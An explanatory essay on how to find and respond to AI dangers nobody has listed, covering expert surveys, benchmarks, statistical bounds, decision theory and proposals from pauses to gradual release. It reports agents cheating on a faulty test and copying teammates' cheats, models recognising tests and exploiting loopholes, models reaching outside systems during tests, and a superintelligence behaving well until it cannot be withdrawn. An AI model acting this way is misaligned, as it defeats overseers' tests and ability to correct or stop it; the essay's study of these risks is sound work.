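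The researchers asked the experts how much harm each of the repository's 24 subdomains would cause by 2030. For every risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures against them. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%, but the estimate for every risk was still at least 5%.

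These numbers are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The definition of catastrophe also covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, which would be far worse. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, though it also depends on the question asked. Over-reliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

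An expert who had thought of a 25th risk would have had to put it under one of the 24 headings or leave it out. The researchers acknowledge that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into their categories. The rating scale didn't suit every risk either. It had no place for harm to an AI system, so experts interpreted the question about AI welfare in different ways, and the researchers left those answers out of their main charts.

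Averaging experts' judgments can hide a warning, as it can with ratings of harm to rights, because one alarmed expert among 100 barely changes the result. The Delphi method helps by letting the others read the lone expert's reasons before the next round. But it helps only if they find those reasons convincing, and they may think a warning about an unfamiliar danger is a mistake.

### Written scenarios

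Another approach is to invent a disaster in detail and estimate what it would cost. The US government's terrorism insurance programme already does this. In one exercise, it told insurers to imagine a car bomb scattering radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, although no such attack has happened in any city. It specified the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind, and asked for the losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers.

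Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want to do the same for AI, repeatedly and on a larger scale:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and revise their estimates.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the overall risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on another.

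Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves a disaster from the third group to the second. This can change the estimate of expected annual losses, which is the number of events per year multiplied by their average cost. If a familiar kind of AI failure happens once in ten years and costs $1 billion, it adds $100 million a year. An imagined one that would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion adds $500 million. An analyst who looked only at history would put the total at $100 million instead of $600 million.

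People tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Detailed stories are a good remedy. They can also calm people, because a frightening idea may look much less likely once someone has to set out every step. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that nobody judges how plausible their own story is.

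But the chance of a bomb on that exact corner at that exact minute was practically zero, so underwriters have to decide which details matter and estimate the chance of any similar attack. Two underwriters could reasonably disagree about which attacks count as similar. Publishing the stories could also give attackers ideas.

Underwriters need more than a test score to make such an estimate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's abilities are a source of risk, not a measure of it. A score on a hacking test, for example, leaves out which targets attackers choose and how good the defences are. The researchers want every estimate to follow a chain of events from the first cause to the final harm, with a likelihood for each link.

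Scenario writing catches more dangers than a list does, because working through a chain of events can reveal a step that nobody had considered. Carpenter and colleagues begin with a remark by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. But writers cannot describe a strategy they are unable to imagine, and the researchers accept that some uncertainty will remain however many stories people write.

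### Fixed tests

Most safety testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can run the same benchmark on every new model and compare the results. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each could detect.

| Kind of risk | Number of benchmarks | What they typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | use fixed prompts to check for familiar problems, such as bias |
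| Known unknowns | 33 | search for new ways to cause a familiar kind of failure |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | test for problems that other machine learning researchers have documented |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | use open methods that can turn up behaviour nobody specified |

The last two benchmarks revealed surprising problems without anyone having to name them first. In one, researchers had language models write the test questions and found that larger models behaved worse than smaller ones in some respects. The other put several models together in games and revealed herding, in which the models followed one another. These became known problems once the findings were published, so a fixed test for herding would now belong in one of the other rows.

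Testing for known dangers is useful, since people foresaw many of the worst harms. A count of benchmarks doesn't show how often developers use each one. But 81% of the benchmarks are in the first row, so a developer could pass dozens of them and learn almost nothing about new dangers. Only 72 of the 210 list the risks they leave out, so the developer may not realise this.

A benchmark score is also a poor guide to how often a problem will arise in use. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful test requests (95.1%). In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% were hateful. Multiplying each of these percentages by the share of test requests that the model did not refuse gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in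 15,000 for hate. A developer has neither of the numbers needed for this calculation if nobody has listed the danger.

### What a clean result proves

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes, usually without any margin of error. The margin matters most when a model passes everything. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

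(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the system 100 million times, the test results are still compatible with 30,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100 million uses would take 300 million clean tests.

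The formula holds only if the tests are independent. If a developer takes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the 10,000 results may provide little more information than 100 would, and the bound could be as high as 3%. The formula also requires testers to recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, and the 30,000 possible failures become 60,000. If no tester would recognise a certain kind of failure, finding none puts no limit on how often it occurs.

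### Open-ended red-teaming

Red-teaming, in which people or software try to make a system fail, can go beyond a fixed list of questions. Software can take a harmful request that a model refuses and reword it thousands of times until one version works. This finds new ways to cause a failure that somebody has already defined. In open-ended red-teaming, testers have time and access to the system but no particular failure to look for.

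The testers find examples of failures that developers can then try to fix. Because the testers look for problems instead of taking a fair sample of ordinary use, their results don't show how often the model fails. If a team reports 40 failures in a week, the model may be unsafe, or the team may be unusually good at finding failures.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that testers' imagination limits what they find, since they choose the prompts and settings. Testers may also miss abilities that a system conceals. Yu and colleagues suggest bringing in people from outside the field and letting the public report failures. This should help with harms that are obvious to the person affected. A benefits claimant, for example, might quickly notice a problem that an engineer wouldn't think to check for. These measures would help much less with a chemical design or a piece of code whose effects no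 human understands.

AI companies have promised very little of this kind of searching. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documents in which 12 AI companies set out how they manage catastrophic risks, and scored each document on 65 criteria. All 12 companies scored between 0% (not mentioned) and 10% (barely acknowledged) on having a process to identify new kinds of risk. None described a deliberate search for new risks, though Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red-teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks".

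The companies scored better on risk identification as a whole, which also covers known risks and modelling how harm could happen. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, while Cohere, Microsoft and Naver scored lowest with 7% each. Even OpenAI scored no higher than 10% for its commitment to looking for unknown risks.

The review covers only what companies promised in their current frameworks, so Anthropic received no credit for the open-ended red-teaming it had described in 2022. The review also predates the new version of Anthropic's framework, published in February 2026. The reviewers work for SaferAI, and they disclose that this non-profit had helped G42 write its framework. Written commitments still matter because a company that searches for unknown risks without promising to do so can stop at any time, and outsiders may not find out.

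### The chance that the next incident is new

Nobody can count the dangers that nobody has thought of, but a record of past incidents can suggest how often a new kind turns up. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Their estimate is:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of incidents

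If a regulator has records of 1,000 incidents, and 20 of them are the only example of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This works because each of those 20 would have looked new if it had arrived last, whereas each of the other 980 would have resembled an earlier incident.

The result can show whether a list is becoming more complete. If the figure falls from 10% to 2%, a regulator has some reason to think that the list now covers most of what is going wrong. But the estimate doesn't show what the new incident will be or how much harm it will do, so a 2% chance of another odd chatbot mistake would look the same as a 2% chance of a new kind of weapon.

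The estimate also depends on how the regulator sorts the incidents. If the regulator used only the repository's 24 subdomains, each might contain several incidents, and the estimate would be 0%. If the regulator described each incident so specifically that no two were alike, the estimate would be 100%. A sensible classification lies somewhere in between, but the mathematics cannot determine where. The file contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so a harm that always escapes notice doesn't affect the estimate.

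### When a new model changes the sample

The 3/n bound and the Good–Turing estimate both work only if future cases come from the same source as past ones. Someone who has caught 1,000 fish in a lake can estimate the chance that the next fish from that lake will be a new species, but the estimate doesn't apply to fish caught in the sea.

A new AI model can change the source in several ways at once. It has different abilities and tendencies, people use it for tasks they would not have given the old model, and developers connect it to new tools. The 10,000 tests of the old model then set no bound on the new model's failure rate, and records of chatbot incidents may include nothing like the mistakes of a system that runs a laboratory.

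A small change can make test results much less reassuring. If a developer adds a feature that accounts for 1% of the 100 million uses, and no test covered anything like it, the tests don't rule out any failure rate in those million uses. The old bound still allows about 29,700 failures in the other 99 million, so the total could be more than a million. The developer can run new tests, but somebody first has to notice that the new uses are different, which may not happen until people start using the feature.

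A superintelligence would make the problem worse. The 3/n bound assumes that failures occur at random, but a system with its own aims could avoid failing until the decision that mattered most.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap between test results and behaviour in use has several causes. Developers can test only a small sample of situations, and users invent prompts and applications that nobody tried. A system may also interact with other AI systems that were not part of the test. These causes would exist even if a model behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it.

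The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A test can contain clues that it is a test, such as an invented company with a password left in an open file. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing may recognize them.

More testing doesn't solve the problem of a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Such a model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it treats as real and never in one it identifies as a test. If it identifies 90% of tests, its developers will see misbehaviour in 0.1% of them, a tenth of the real rate. If it identifies all of them, they will see none, and running ten times as many tests would only make them more confident in the wrong answer. They would do better to make the tests harder to distinguish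 from real work, or to check what the model does after release.

Testers can also overlook what happens during a test. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests, and that some of these cases were discovered only in later reviews. A company may therefore record no problems for a test that went wrong.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even an honest, realistic and carefully checked test can examine the wrong thing. Developers usually test one AI agent at a time, but companies increasingly use many agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens when agents can see each other's work. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

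Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests for checking the code contained a mistake. In a simplified example, the test might expect a program to add two and two and get five, so a correct program would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent violated its explicit instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

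In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' code. Code that passed the tests appeared in the file as "accepted", even if the agent that wrote it had cheated. The results below are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
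| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

A developer who tested this model alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time, but the same model, with the same rule in its instructions, cheated almost every time once it had seen a teammate get away with cheating. The AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

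Vaid offers two explanations. An agent may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or it may learn from the file how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. There is evidence for both. When the file noted that an auditor had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same, so the label matters. But 68% is still very high, and approval can hardly explain why agents copied a cheat that had been rejected.

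The label could also start the cheating. When teams started with an empty file, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team file without it. Testing a single agent could have caught this part of the problem, but only if the tester had used the exact wording the agents would later see.

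Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. None of the code had an "accepted" label. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% cheated after three rounds. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better if no earlier cheat had an "accepted" label. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the label was absent and 82% when it was present.

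Failures that spread like this also undermine the 3/n bound, which assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. A company whose agents rarely fail individually could go a long time without an incident and then have hundreds of them fail at once.

The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

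Researchers had already thought of the general danger. The AI Risk Repository has a heading for risks from interacting agents, though few of its source documents mention them, and earlier studies had shown that cheating could spread from one agent to another. But a developer who read that heading would still have had to guess that a single word in a shared file could make so much difference. Vaid also gave the networks a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a developer who tested only that problem would have seen no cheating.

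## What to do when the dangers cannot be listed

Even a thorough search will miss some dangers, and governments and companies still have to decide whether to build, release or ban an AI system. The standard way to compare options is to calculate the expected value of each, by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The result can be badly wrong if the list of outcomes is incomplete.

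In the 1920s, Australian officials released a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and misses the possibility that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth destroyed the cactus, but Australia was less lucky with the cane toad, which it imported in 1935 to control beetles and has never eradicated.

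### Reserving probability for the unknown

One solution is to add an outcome called "something nobody has thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all, and give it a probability. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the release of a new AI system, and its advisers agree on these figures:

| Outcome | Probability | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The system works as intended | 94% | +100 |
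| It fails in a known way | 5% | −200 |
| Something nobody has thought of | 1% | −L |

If refusing permission is worth zero, the expected value of release in billions of dollars is:

0.94 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 − 0.01 × L = 84 − 0.01L

Release is worth 74 if L is 1,000 and −116 if L is 20,000, so the government should allow it in the first case and refuse it in the second. The break-even point is a loss of $8.4 trillion, or about 7% of a year's world output. Two advisers can therefore agree on every listed outcome and on the chance of a surprise, yet reach opposite conclusions because they assume different values of L. Neither can settle the argument with evidence, because nobody can describe the outcome they disagree about.

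Refusing permission may also have consequences that nobody has thought of. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) mentions French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever, which the doctors did not know mosquitoes could carry. The government therefore needs to compare how much each option changes the risk. If it faced the same 1% chance of the same loss, L, whether or not it allowed the release, L would cancel out and release would be better by 84.

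Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can reserve probability for everything they have missed. To define "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those they cannot describe. But people can sensibly allow for a broad class of outcomes they expect to be able to describe later. For example, someone may choose a film festival over an evening at home partly because they hope to discover a genre they have never heard of.

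The two philosophers apply this to a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker could prefer to go ahead in every listed case and still decide against it because of what the list might be missing. This caution is consistent with maximising expected value as long as the calculation includes the catch-all.

Choosing the numbers is harder. Some economists base the probability reserved for unlisted dangers on how often a person has overlooked things in the past, but that record would not show how bad the next surprise could be.

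*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* recommends using a range of figures and calling one option better only if it has the higher expected value for every figure in the range. If L could be anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000, neither release nor refusal is better by this rule. This result accurately reflects how little the advisers know, but the government still has to choose between release and refusal.

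*Unawareness as a computational constraint* replies that someone who has missed a possibility is like someone who has not finished a calculation. On this view, it is reasonable to use a single best estimate even if it is likely to change. This is less convincing when further thought would not reveal the missing outcome. An 11th-century householder, for example, could have thought about cooling for a lifetime without arriving at the air conditioner.

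### Revising beliefs after a surprise

When people discover a new possibility, they have to fit it in with what they already believed. Karni and Vierø propose that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. They call this reverse Bayesianism, because ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out and this rule adds them. If A and B are old possibilities that cannot both be true, P is a probability before the discovery and P⁺ is one after it, then:

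P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose a company finds that someone has copied its confidential files. Investigators put the probability that a hacker did it at 60% and that an employee did it at 40%. They then realize that one of the company's AI agents could have done it, and give this a probability of 20%. Reverse Bayesianism does not help them choose that figure, but it does require them to divide the remaining 80% in the old ratio of three to two, which gives 48% for the hacker and 32% for the employee.

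Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that learning of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, a woman tells her partner that she has to work late, and the partner then sees her enter their best friend's house. The partner concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to the partner. The partner had already considered both an affair and an ordinary friendship, but should now think an affair less likely relative to a friendship than before.

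The same thing can happen in AI testing. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model would always pass a certain test, and the developer expects an unsafe one to pass one time in nine. When the model passes, the developer is 90% sure that it is safe. The developer then realises that an unsafe model might recognise the test and behave well, which is one cause of the evaluation gap. If an unsafe model would pass half the time, the developer should be only 67% sure. Under reverse Bayesianism, the odds that the model is safe would have stayed at nine to one.

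A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, with the developer first adding the new possibility without changing the odds and then learning something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because a spontaneous change of mind is hard to justify. They conclude that reverse Bayesianism is right only when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, and that no general rule determines which beliefs people should keep. A safety team that discovers an unexpected danger should therefore recheck its earlier conclusions, even those that seem unrelated.

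### Collingridge's dilemma

When a government waits for surprises and deals with them as they come, the results are often bad. David Collingridge, a British academic, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

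One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood how exhaust fumes harmed health, cities had grown up around driving. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be mistakes. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

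People can sometimes control a harmful technology after it has come into wide use. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, although the gases were in use all over the world. It helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and that industry could develop substitutes. An AI system that hospitals and banks had built their work around might be harder to replace. A superintelligence might also act to prevent its own regulation.

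### Stopping before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), human extinction is the expected result of building one with anything like current methods. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

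A briefing by MIRI (2024) calls for an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence and tight control over what developers need to build it. Since no government is ready to agree to this, MIRI wants governments to build an "off-switch" first, so they could shut development down if they later decided to.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim this figure is precise. He chose it because experts still disagree about the most basic questions, and he expects them to keep disagreeing until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

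Irving's argument relies mostly on dangers people can already name. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists the four skills he thinks an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He says these are very close to what companies already train for. Any unlisted danger would add to these, and a pause would guard against it without anyone having to name it.

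Others want a ban or a delay. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before another warning shot. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Project member Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

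A ban is difficult mainly because it has to hold everywhere. If careful countries stopped and a reckless one continued in secret, the reckless one would build the first superintelligence. MIRI accepts that a worldwide ban is "a large ask", but answers that it does not matter who builds the system because everyone would die anyway. That reasoning is sound for someone nearly certain of extinction, but someone who puts the chance at 10% has good reason to care who builds it first.

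In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving argued that an agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could slow development. He added that the company heads do not want to act alone. If ten people each had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all ten would agree only about 11% of the time. In practice, each might be more willing once the others had agreed, but someone would have to agree first.

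A pause also produces little direct evidence about dangers that appear only in systems nobody has built. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports creating an off switch but partly disagrees with a long halt.

### Advancing in steps

OpenAI has long favoured releasing AI gradually, which it calls iterative deployment. In a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI, it argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt, and let developers learn from mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low. A cautious developer would release each system to a small group, watch what happens, and expand access only if nothing goes wrong. The developer must also be able to withdraw the system.

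Suppose a system harms one user in 10,000 in a way that nobody foresaw. The first 1,000 users will probably all be fine, but among 100,000 users about ten will be harmed. If the developer notices those cases and withdraws the system, it prevents nearly all of the 10,000 cases expected among 100 million users.

Being able to withdraw a system also reduces the losses from surprises. If the government in the earlier example could withdraw the system in time to prevent 90% of the loss from unlisted dangers, the break-even point would rise from $8.4 trillion to $84 trillion.

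Monitoring can be slow, though, even when experts know how to do it. The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after launch, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Researchers later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart disease is so common that a doctor with one or two affected patients had little reason to suspect the drug.

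A developer can withdraw a system that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Withdrawal is also difficult if users depend on the system. A hospital that replaced its booking staff with an AI system cannot switch it off at short notice unless it has kept another way of making appointments.

These steps may fail completely against a superintelligence with its own aims, which could behave well at each stage until nobody could withdraw it. The early stages also test weaker systems or smaller roles, so the first stage at which a system could resist withdrawal would be a new experiment, and people might not be able to repeat it.

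### Building resilience and reforming institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people rely too much on making the AI itself safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, including some that do not depend on controlling who has a model or how it behaves. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these.

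Resilience helps with unlisted dangers because one defence can protect against many of them. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week could get through a cyberattack, a power cut or a faulty AI update without its managers having to predict which was coming.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials will take years, but they also want to ask, for example, whether researchers could do more drug testing by computer simulation.

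This approach assumes there will be time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's abilities improve. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the comparison holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

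MacAskill and Moorhouse are less confident that institutions could keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they compare tenfold faster technological change to living through the past century with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They therefore want to start some reforms now, such as an agreement to share power, which may be feasible only before the rapid progress begins. They also suggest spreading data centres and the main chip suppliers across democratic countries, so that no single group can take control.

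A society can recover only from disasters it survives, however, and resilience works less well against an intelligent opponent than against an accident such as a flood, because a superintelligence could study a hospital's emergency plan and adapt to it. Resilience also does little about harm that nobody notices, because nobody would know to start the recovery.

### Using AI to look for dangers

If humans cannot imagine everything a superintelligence might do, another AI system may be able to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build and test AI tools for advice, negotiation and working out what is true, so that people are already using them widely when progress speeds up. They also warn that people cannot leave every problem to AI, since some will arise before a trustworthy superintelligence exists.

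In 2018, before he called for a pause, Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed one method of this kind, called debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less capable judge decides who is right. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

"AI safety via debate" reports a test in which an honest system and a dishonest one debated which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were picked at random from the digit, and 88.9% of the time when the two systems took turns choosing them. The dishonest system could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them. In a debate about a new drug or weapon, however, the judge might be unable to check the facts that each side presented.

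An AI system that checks other systems for faults also has to be checked. Engineers could plant 100 faults in a system and see how many the checker finds. If it finds 95, it is good at finding that kind of fault, but engineers can plant only faults they have thought of. A checker built by the same company from similar data may also share the blind spots of the system it examines. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI systems, which may not share their developers' goals, to make a superintelligence safe.

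An AI checker's warnings are easier to verify than its assurances. If it reports that a certain sequence of buttons makes a medical pump deliver an overdose, engineers can press the buttons and see, but they have no comparable test for a report that the pump is safe. Developers could therefore use AI to add to their list of dangers without letting it approve a release. They would still miss any danger that the AI overlooked or withheld.

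### What the disagreements depend on

The choice between these responses depends above all on whether people would survive the first serious surprise. Suppose there is a probability q that humanity does not survive any given serious surprise, so its chance of surviving n of them is (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving 20 surprises, and it can use the early ones to make the later ones less dangerous. If q is 50%, it has only an even chance of surviving the first one and learning from it.

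Resilience and gradual release both depend on learning from early failures, so they make sense if q is small. If q is large, only stopping in advance helps, unless AI checkers can find the danger before it causes harm. It then matters whether people could trust those checkers, and whether a ban would last longer than a secret project would need to succeed.

People also disagree about whether abilities will arrive gradually. MIRI expects AI to spend little time near human level, and points to the board game Go. Programs had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, but within about a year they no longer lost matches to the best. AlphaGo Zero started untrained and surpassed every human player in three days.

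Go suits fast learning because AlphaGo Zero could play nearly five million games against itself in those three days, whereas nobody can run drug trials that quickly. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When AI agents attempted open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

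Even if an AI system improved only a little each month, it could still pass the point at which people could no longer switch it off. Developers who advance in steps would need to recognise that point and stop before reaching it, so they would need the same off switch that MIRI wants.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If AI agents began to do good open-ended research on AI, that would be early evidence of the sudden change that Narayanan names as an exception. It is harder to say what evidence should change the minds of those who want a ban, because they expect the decisive surprise to kill everyone and would not be reassured by surviving several smaller ones.
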